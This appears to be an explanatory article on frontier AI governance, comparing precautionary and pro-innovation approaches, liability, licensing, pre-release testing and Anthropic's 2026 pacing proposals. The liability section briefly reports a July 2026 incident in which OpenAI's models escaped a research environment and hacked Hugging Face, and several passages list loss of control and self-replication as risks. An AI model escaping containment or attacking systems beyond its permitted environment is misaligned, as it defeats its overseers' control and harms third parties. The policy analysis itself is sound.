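# Precaution and innovation in frontier AI governance: where the trade-off is real and where it is overstated

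## What precaution and innovation mean in frontier AI rules

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, government practices and company rules that apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Much of the disagreement in the field is about what to do when a developer has finished a new model whose benefits are easy to see but whose potential harm is uncertain. Early users already get good work out of it. Testers have found worrying abilities, but nobody knows who would use them or whether the safeguards would hold. A regulator with the power to act must decide, before the evidence is complete, whether to allow the release, attach conditions to it, delay it or forbid it.

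In April 2026, the US company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. This ability helps both defenders who want to patch vulnerabilities and attackers who want to exploit them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the episode led a White House that had opposed AI regulation to consider government review of such models before release. President Trump signed an order in June that made the review voluntary.

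A regulator can mistakenly block, delay or burden a model that would have done more good than harm, or mistakenly allow the release of a model that does more harm than good. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), an economics working paper from Lancaster University, treats these as the two errors of a statistical test, with the first mistake as a false alarm and the second as a missed detection.

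A mistaken permission has victims and usually leads to an inquiry. The harm from a mistaken restriction is harder to see, because the people who would have gained from an undiscovered drug or a product delayed by a year never learn who they are. A regulator who fears blame will therefore lean towards restriction. A developer leans towards release, since it collects the revenue while outsiders bear much of the harm.

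### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when officials wanted to act on acid rain and North Sea pollution before scientists had settled the causes. It now has more than twenty definitions, which differ enough that people arguing about the principle often mean different rules.

The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a modest rule that still lets a government decline to act because a measure costs too much or would not work. It also leaves open who has the burden of proof.

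Six years later, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists agreed on the best-known strong form at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if some links of cause and effect remain unproven, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent instead of the public. It drops the condition that the harm be serious and any mention of cost. SEHN interpreted this to mean that those responsible for an activity must vouch that it is harmless.

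Read literally, that means the activity waits until someone shows it to be safe. The Wingspread group did not go quite that far. It also asked for an examination of every alternative, including no action, and never said how much proof is enough. The environmentalist Brent Blackwelder did say in 2002, arguing that risky activities should stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. That is more certainty than any criminal court demands, and no developer could provide it for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything that people will do with one. Anyone who wants developers to prove safety first therefore has to define what would count as proof, which is most of the difficulty.

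The strong form of precaution also appears outside environmentalism. After the Mythos release, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council under a president committed to deregulating AI, said the administration might require models with significant security implications to go through a process so that they are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

### The innovation principle and its stronger relatives

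The innovation principle began as an industry proposal. OECD's *The PP and innovation* recounts that in 2013 the European Risk Forum, a group of industrial companies, wrote to the presidents of the three main EU institutions. The forum asked lawmakers to assess and address the impact on innovation whenever they consider a policy or regulation. Campaigners have criticized the principle for its industry origin ever since. *Innovation principle trap* (2018), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, quotes the forum's account of its backers, who included the chief executives of twenty-two of the world's largest corporate investors in innovation. That origin does not settle whether the principle is a bad one, but it is a good reason to read the wording closely, especially "address", which could mean anything from noting a lost benefit to preventing every such loss.

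The European Commission took up a mild form of the idea in 2016. The Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* describes the principle as requiring officials to consider innovation when they prepare and carry out EU law, while upholding Europe's standards. Tool #22 in the Commission's lawmaking handbook gives officials instructions for doing this. It refers them to measures such as sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it, and regulatory sandboxes, which let a firm try out a new product under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed.

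In practice the duty has been light. Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, reviewed 219 impact assessments, the studies that accompany proposed EU laws, from 2020 to 2025. Only 40, or 18%, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had reported 35% for 2017–2018. Some of the proposals have little to do with innovation, so 100% would be an unreasonable benchmark. Still, after ten years, the innovation principle lacks a clear legal basis and an agreed definition, whereas the EU's treaties require precaution in environmental policy. Critics who think the principle has neutralised precaution in Europe and companies that hope to rely on it both overestimate its force.

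Some American advocates go much further and support permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms once they appear. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who popularised the phrase, makes an exception where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he describes a choice between a legal default closer to a red light and one closer to a green light, and grants that many hybrids lie in between.

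By then, the philosopher Max More had turned the green-light default into a formal rival to precaution. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which grew out of a 2004 summit held by More's Extropy Institute, places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. More mainly objects that people who invoke precaution imagine the worst case for going ahead but no harm from holding back. More argues that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, they would have gone without chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

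More's rule is less permissive than the rhetoric suggests. It allows restrictions only where a harm is both significantly probable and severe, calls for measures proportionate to the likely effects, and includes a trigger for revisiting each decision. Two of its provisions conflict when applied to frontier AI. The rule ranks known and proven threats above hypothetical ones, which gives an AI-assisted pandemic low priority because one has never happened. But it also ranks irreversible effects above temporary ones, which would raise that priority.

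### Which versions fit together

The weak forms are compatible, because together weak precaution and the Commission's innovation principle only keep a government from ignoring uncertain harms or lost benefits. A regulator can follow both by estimating the harm a rule might prevent and the benefits it might block, then comparing the two.

Kaivanto makes the point with signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether noisy evidence shows a real signal. When the expected loss from a mistaken restriction is small enough relative to that from a mistaken permission, the best policy is to stop the technology now, even on poor evidence. When it is large enough, the best policy is to allow the technology, even on poor evidence. The regulator does best to wait and monitor in the "amber zone" between these two cases. A sandbox belongs in that zone because its limits on time and scale cap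 the damage while everyone learns. Sandboxes suit a specific product, such as software that reads X-rays, better than a general-purpose model whose uses no one can limit.

The OECD chapter reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment in which a regulator with modern scientific knowledge must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Knowing about global warming, the regulator could defensibly refuse, but that would also mean refusing industrialisation. Instead of a single yes-or-no decision, the OECD suggests authorising the engine with periodic reviews of its effects, or running small pilots first. This is sensible advice, but the example makes it look easier to apply than it might be elsewhere, because steam engines spread over decades and reviewers could have kept up.

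The strong forms of the two principles are incompatible. The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on the developer, and More puts it on the would-be regulator. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it normally is for a new frontier model, Wingspread's rule requires the developer to stop, while More's lets it proceed. Some people on each side go further and treat what they want to protect, whether nature or the freedom to innovate, as something no gain elsewhere could outweigh, so weighing harms against benefits cannot settle their disagreement.

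Two officials who accept the weak forms may both count every risk and benefit and still reach opposite decisions about a particular model, because one puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in a million. Their disagreement is about facts, so better evidence could narrow it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Evidence of a technology's harms tends to come late. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people could still change the technology easily, but they cannot foresee its harms. By the time they can see them, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

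Frontier models fit the description well. Before release, a developer can test only a small sample of what millions of users will try. A year after release, other companies have built products on the model and would be harmed if it were withdrawn. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reach the late stage on the day of release because nobody can recall the copies.

According to the OECD, the European Environment Agency has observed that by the time there is clear evidence that a technology causes harm, its developers have often modified it and can claim that the new version is safe. The agency concludes that governments should act on earlier warnings and weaker evidence than scientists would want before declaring a cause proven. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a finding about one model may have little relevance to the model people are using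 when the finding is published.

Supporters of precaution read the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to act early, while acting is still easy. Thierer has pointed out that this framing implicitly favours controlling technologies when people know least about what they are good for. Restrictions, like technologies, can also become entrenched, a problem More's scheduled review tries to address. Collingridge himself recommended what he called intelligent trial and error: small steps, decentralised decisions, designs that people can still alter, and mistakes small enough to learn from. Whether that is possible with frontier AI depends on how large the worst mistakes could be, which is where the two camps disagree most.

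### Safety frameworks, thresholds and training compute

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, from US state bills to voluntary industry commitments. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them.

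Most of the rules apply only to models or developers above a measured threshold. Lawmakers have relied mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it measures the size of the effort and doesn't directly measure danger. Several US bills add a test of the developer's revenue or spending. The June 2026 executive order, as published in the Federal Register, instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, with the help of classified tests of their hacking abilities.

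### The kinds of rule that "regulation" covers

People use the one word for measures that have very little in common. From lightest to heaviest:

1. Disclosure: the developer has to publish its safety framework, and sometimes the results of its risk assessments.
2. Incident reporting: the developer has to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong, within 72 hours under New York's law.
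3. Outside audit: an independent assessor checks the developer's compliance. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to the law firm that published Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Legislators in California and New York wrote outside checks into drafts of their own laws and then took them out.
4. Pre-release review: a government or other outside body tests the model before the public can use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does so by agreement with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
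5. Licensing: the developer needs official permission to release a model, or even to train it. OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models in 2023.
6. Limits on pace: the government restricts how fast capabilities may advance, for example with a ceiling on training compute that rises a little each year.
7. A ban: nobody may build or release models of a certain kind.

The further down this list a rule is, the more harm it does if it mistakenly restricts a harmless model, and the increase is steep. Under a disclosure rule, the developer loses some staff time and perhaps a little confidentiality, but users get the model without delay. Licensing makes them wait for the regulator's decision, while a ban means they never get the model and no one finds out what it would have been good for. Rules further down the list also protect better against mistakenly allowing a dangerous model. A disclosure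 rule offers less protection because a company can publish an honest safety framework and still release such a model.

We therefore can't judge whether precaution is worth the burden without naming the specific measure. Much public argument skips this step. A reporting duty imposes a lighter burden than a ban or a licensing requirement, so an estimate of the burden of one can't settle whether another is justified.

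The ranking is rough. A fast licensing office could delay a release less than a slow reviewer, and an annual audit need not delay any release. A review also becomes a licence once the reviewer can block a release, or once companies believe they cannot refuse the review. Some officials had likened the planned federal oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. The order's final text expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system.

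American state legislators have so far favored relatively light precautions. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act applies in the European Union, together with a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. It has Executive Order 14409 of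 June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and a voluntary framework under that order. An official described the framework as final in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but Conner reported that the administration had not released the text by mid-October.

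## The case for letting innovation go first

Adam Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan made the case for permissionless innovation to computer scientists in 2018, in Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*. Versions of it are now common at free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes a similar argument.

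They all accept some role for law. Thierer and O'Sullivan gave regulators ten recommendations, including removing barriers to entry, waiting for insurance markets to develop, and adopting "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems". They oppose requiring official approval before anyone may proceed. In testimony to Congress, Thierer called Europe's approach "regulate-first" and America's "try-first".

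### The people a delay leaves out

Supporters of permissionless innovation emphasize that mistaken restrictions have no visible victims. Thierer and O'Sullivan give the example of misoprostol, a gastric ulcer treatment that the US Food and Drug Administration was slow to approve in the 1980s. They say the delay caused up to 15,000 deaths.

Their larger example is the driverless car. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and they cite an estimate that autonomous vehicles could cut such deaths by up to 90%. The Mercatus Center, the free-market research centre where Thierer then worked, used a model to estimate that a 5% regulatory delay would lead to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400.

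Thierer later added that the harm from delaying a product compounds. Engineers improve a product by releasing it, watching it fail and fixing it, so a rule that delays the first version also delays the better ones that would have followed. In his essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he cites J. Storrs Hall's argument that regulation broke this learning process in nuclear power and advanced aviation.

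The bias is real, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Both the 15,000 lives and the 90% are upper limits, and the car figures include the deaths a delay would cause but not any it might prevent. People can also overlook the benefits of caution, because if a safety rule prevents a pandemic, nobody learns whose life it saved. The argument therefore works best for cars and medicines, where harms are frequent enough to count, and less well for rare catastrophes.

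### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the same neglected harms to argue against the strong precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he points out that every side of a decision carries risks. A ban can also cause serious harm. For example, a country that forbids nuclear power may burn more coal. An official who applied the strong principle consistently would therefore have to reject both the technology and the ban on it.

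Mythos presents the same problem. It could help both attackers and defenders, so the strong precautionary principle forbids both releasing and withholding it. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on the vivid new danger and overlook the familiar ones.

This is a good objection to the strong form, but it doesn't apply to the weak form. It shows that somebody has to weigh the risks, not that innovation should be allowed by default. Sunstein went on to propose a narrower rule for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Governments would guard against the worst outcomes while still considering the cost. Several frontier risks would plausibly qualify.

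### What a regulator can know in advance

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner could collect it. Hayek was writing about prices, but supporters of permissionless innovation apply the idea to technology. They argue that what matters most about a general-purpose model is how people will use it, and that people don't know this themselves before release. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, compares presuming to know where AI is headed today with presuming to know in 1996 where the internet was headed.

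Bronwyn Howell, who teaches decision-making under uncertainty in New Zealand and is a fellow at AEI, took the argument further in an interview in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). Regulators know that a new medicine might harm the people who take it, and earlier tests give them some idea of a safe dose. With a language model, they don't know which harms to look for. Howell doubts that developers know much better, because although they understand the engineering, they may misjudge how society will use the result.

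Regulators who lack this knowledge base their rules on the previous technology. Howell's example is the requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of a motor car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. The rule also taught pedestrians to watch the man instead of the car, which left them unprepared when he was no longer there. Thierer adds that such rules tend to remain in force. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey finding that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once.

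Howell advises waiting for more information and keeping remedies ready in case disaster happens. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends case-by-case rules for specific applications instead of general rules for the models.

But if nobody can know what a model will do, the developer can't know that it is safe. This ignorance is a reason to delay regulation if people can undo their mistakes, and otherwise a reason to delay release. Regulators are also less ignorant than this argument implies. Anthropic knew about Mythos's hacking ability before deciding who would get access to the model. Testing for one dangerous ability takes far less foresight than predicting every use of a model, though somebody has to think of the ability first.

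### Who gains from the rules

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it burdens small companies more than large ones. Howell expects AI regulation to create so much overhead that only very well-funded firms could take part. Thierer has told Congress that costly and contradictory state rules would decimate "Little Tech".

Large companies also have the experts and lobbyists to shape what officials write, a process known as regulatory capture. Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this. In an October 2025 post, quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By March 2026 he had a stronger argument. *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026), from the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America, reports that he allowed that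 Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but said that making companies ask Washington's permission to release models would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because even a sincere safety advocate could propose a rule that locks out competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August that the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or training budget (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). His colleague Jack Clark had earlier defended simple rules with thresholds that protect startups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*). Anthropic has an obvious interest here, but most current rules do apply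 only above a threshold.

Thresholds protect a ten-person startup but do less for a company that is about to become a frontier developer, which is where extra competition would matter most. But Sacks himself calls the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it became one without any federal licensing. Amodei attributes the concentration mainly to the cost of computing power, which seems right. Regulatory capture is a serious reason to worry about licensing, but it doesn't explain why so few companies are at the frontier today. Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier lab.

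### Liability instead of permission

If regulators don't act first, courts have to deal with much of the harm AI causes. Thierer and O'Sullivan point to the law on defective products, negligence, contracts and property, as well as class actions and consumer-protection agencies' power to police deceptive practices. Specialist agencies already oversee AI in medicine, share trading and cars.

Liability has an advantage if the knowledge argument is right. A court judges harm that has already happened, so it doesn't need to predict it. The developer, who knows more about the model than any official, decides how much caution is worthwhile, knowing it will have to pay for a failure.

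Sacks relied on this reasoning in September 2026. Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow down and asking for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Sacks answered that the companies were the frontier and could simply slow down. He told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

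According to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, Sacks then told Bloomberg that he agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that companies releasing unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases. This position is tougher than it first sounds, because a developer that never needed a regulator's approval can't cite that approval as a defense in court.

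Correcting harm afterwards works only if the harm is bounded, somebody can trace it to a company, and the company can pay for it. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn. Its expected loss would be just under $1 billion, so it would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would leave society $15 billion better off on average. A startup worth $500 million would have an expected loss of only $500,000. Liability thus gives the weakest incentive to the small companies that supporters of permissionless innovation most want to protect. Insurance helps with ordinary accidents, but no insurer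 could cover a $20 trillion loss.

Howell wonders whether rules aimed at the richest developers amount to a "de facto insurance fund", because those firms can afford the damages. She sees this as a drawback because it puts all the risk on a few companies, and she suggests that society should bear some of it in return for the benefits. That may be fair, but it would further weaken the developer's incentive.

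Harm is also difficult to trace, and Howell's own evidence on this point counts against relying on the courts. She notes that developers of open models don't control who uses them later. An attacker could download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and stay anonymous, leaving the victims with nobody useful to sue. By contrast, liability is well suited to cases like the July 2026 incident Kahn describes, in which OpenAI's models escaped a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own, the damage was limited, and the company could pay.

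Thierer and O'Sullivan also recommended keeping and expanding immunities that protect intermediaries when third parties misuse a service. Giving developers such immunity would block many of the lawsuits that are supposed to replace prior approval. Sacks's version avoids this conflict. Europe is moving toward his position on liability. From December 9, 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove the maker was careless.

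### How supporters answer for catastrophic risks

Some supporters think the danger is exaggerated. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* describes fears of an AI apocalypse as highly speculative and wants new legislation only where existing law demonstrably falls short. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Howell pointed to a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number relative to how much people used the systems. The count offers some reassurance about everyday harm but very little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, which wouldn't appear in the count until it happened.

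Thierer makes an exception to the green-light default, reserving the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he puts autonomous weapons in that category. The scope of the exception depends on how the "or" is read. If any one of those conditions is enough, an unlikely but catastrophic attack with a frontier model qualifies, and Thierer's position comes close to Sunstein's. If a harm must also be highly probable, the exception covers almost none of the risks that worry safety researchers. Thierer also asks critics to prove the danger with risk analysis, which suggests the narrower reading.

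In their interview, Pethokoukis also raised the worry that a disaster could produce a severe backlash, so preventing one might favour innovation in the long run. Howell replied that this assumes people know what to regulate against. They now have a fairly good idea, at least for hacking.

### The light rules many of them accept

Several people in this camp now support more than lawsuits. Sacks told Bloomberg that national transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* praised the administration's plan for legislation, but noted that the plan had no transparency or testing requirements for frontier developers and urged Congress to standardise disclosure nationally. Huddleston prefers narrow rules for specific applications and accepts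 that cybersecurity may need one.

Disclosure rules fit the knowledge argument better than the argument's supporters usually admit. A duty to publish test results or report incidents doesn't require officials to predict anything, and it gives them some of the information they lack.

The other common demand is for one national standard. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) warns of 50 competing state regimes. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, says a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it is a single statute that overrides state laws. Thierer has asked for a moratorium on new AI mandates to give innovators a "learning period".

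After the November elections, Cato published *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026). Londono observes that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that any bill must survive the veto of a president who favours light regulation. Londono hopes the result will be a law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

How much protection such a law would give depends on what it replaces. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced one such bill, the draft Great American AI Act, in June 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges it worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

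## The case for proving safety before release

Supporters of binding precaution accept that courts can handle most of the harm AI will do. But they think a few dangers from frontier models could kill too many people, or spread too far, for a lawsuit to put right. For these dangers, they want someone outside the company to examine the model before release and have the legal power to block the release.

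### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer that holds back a safe model can release it next year and still provide most of the benefit, but one that releases a dangerous model may have no way to take it back. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a thief can copy a closed one. Courts can't bring back the victims of an engineered epidemic or collect $20 trillion in damages from a company worth $1 trillion.

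Evidence of the danger may also come too late to act on. The first clear proof that a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon might be an outbreak. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons to expect such problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly.

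The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a step is irreversible and better information is on the way, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous and would then cause a loss *L*. A review before release would catch the danger with probability *d*, but if the model is safe, the delay costs society benefits worth *b*. Reviewing first is worthwhile when

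*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $20 trillion loss, a review that catches half of all dangerous models prevents an expected loss of $10 billion. The review is therefore worth having if the delay costs less than about that much. If the developer could switch the model off after release and limit the damage to $20 billion, the same review would be worth only $10 million, and it would probably be better to release the model and watch it closely.

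The case therefore depends mostly on whether people can limit the damage after release. It also depends on *d*, because a delay doesn't improve safety unless someone learns or fixes something during it. The formula leaves out false alarms. A review that wrongly fails a safe model could deprive society of all the model's benefits, and a real regulator would have to count that loss too.

The claim that benefits can wait is the weakest part of the argument, because a cure that arrives next year can't help someone who dies this year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Deaths like his belong in *b*, and counting them makes long delays harder to justify, but it doesn't make *b* larger than every possible *L*.

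### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

Sunstein objected that strong precaution forbids every option, including precaution itself. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposed the Anti-Catastrophe Principle as an alternative. Under this principle, when some outcomes would be catastrophic and their likelihood can't be estimated, regulators should choose the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

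Sunstein limited the rule by saying that regulators should look for the cheapest effective measure, consider who pays for it, and reject any precaution that creates a catastrophic risk of its own.

Comparing worst cases avoids paralysis because it ranks the options instead of rejecting each one that carries a risk. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, the worst case was that attackers would break into banks and power grids before anyone could patch them. If it had shown the model to nobody, defenders might have learned of the same vulnerabilities from an attacker with a similar model. Giving vetted defenders early access has a milder worst case than either.

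Maximin ignores probability, so a regulator needs a minimum standard of plausibility. Otherwise, the most extreme scenario anyone could imagine would decide every case. The paralysis also returns when both options could end in catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anyone who considers that a catastrophe too has to estimate which disaster is more likely, but Sunstein's rule was meant for cases where nobody can make that estimate.

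### Licensing, and what legislators took from it

Anderljung and colleagues wrote the best-known early proposal for licensing frontier models. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They wanted a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. For enforcement, they considered letting an authority penalise violations, or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and potentially to develop one.

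"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" calls self-regulation an important first step that is unlikely to be enough. It also warns against stifling innovation and acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise to use in a regulation.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how a government could gradually phase in a requirement to prove safety before release. At first, a company would only notify the government of a large training run. Later, it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually, it would need approval before training and again before release. Governments could enforce this by denying advanced chips to any company that refused. Belfield would start oversight before training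 because people often discover what a model can do only after training or even deploying it.

Legislators have adopted the less demanding parts of these plans: disclosure, incident reporting and, in Illinois, audits. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. No US law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. The campaign group ControlAI still wants a regulator that would issue three tiers of licence and ban some capabilities, including unauthorised self-replication and autonomous self-improvement.

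### Testing with the power to block

Three proposals now compete for the stricter half, and people often run them together. The mildest is mandatory testing. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He proposed that qualified third parties test each model above a compute threshold for four risks:

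- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The testers could work for a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release, but only over these four risks and with protections against political favouritism. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that fines would rise with repeated violations and depend on global revenue.

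OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the main difference between the two is that OpenAI's evaluator can't block a release.

The strength of a power to block models depends on the rule for inconclusive tests, which Amodei's essay leaves unclear. In one sentence he wants to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement did. But in the list that follows, the government may block a model if it determines that the risks are unacceptable, which puts the burden on the government, as More's rule does.

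Anthropic later put the burden of proof on the government in a draft bill that it shared with congressional offices and that *Politico* obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, a list that leaves out automated AI research.

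Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Much of the problem is the word "imminent", because a model that could help build a biological weapon might pose a grave risk for years without anyone being able to show that an attack is close. Precaution makes the most sense for this kind of danger.

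### Pacing

Pacing limits how quickly one model follows another, whereas testing deals with one model at a time. Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026 and said he didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Under his proposal, frontier developers would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China.

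In November, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes most of them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
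3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. A speed limit: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models.
5. Pacing the frontier: an agency can stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The emphasis on internal use is new, and it is important because a model that a company uses only for its own research could still escape or be stolen by a spy. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A duty that starts at deployment in that sense wouldn't cover a model used only internally.

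Michael Parekh judges in his newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that Amodei's second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. That seems right, and it puts his proposal close to what Anderljung and colleagues floated in 2023. Parekh also notes that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capability the same day without naming any role for government. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes passages in which Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep developers liable for harm even when they comply.

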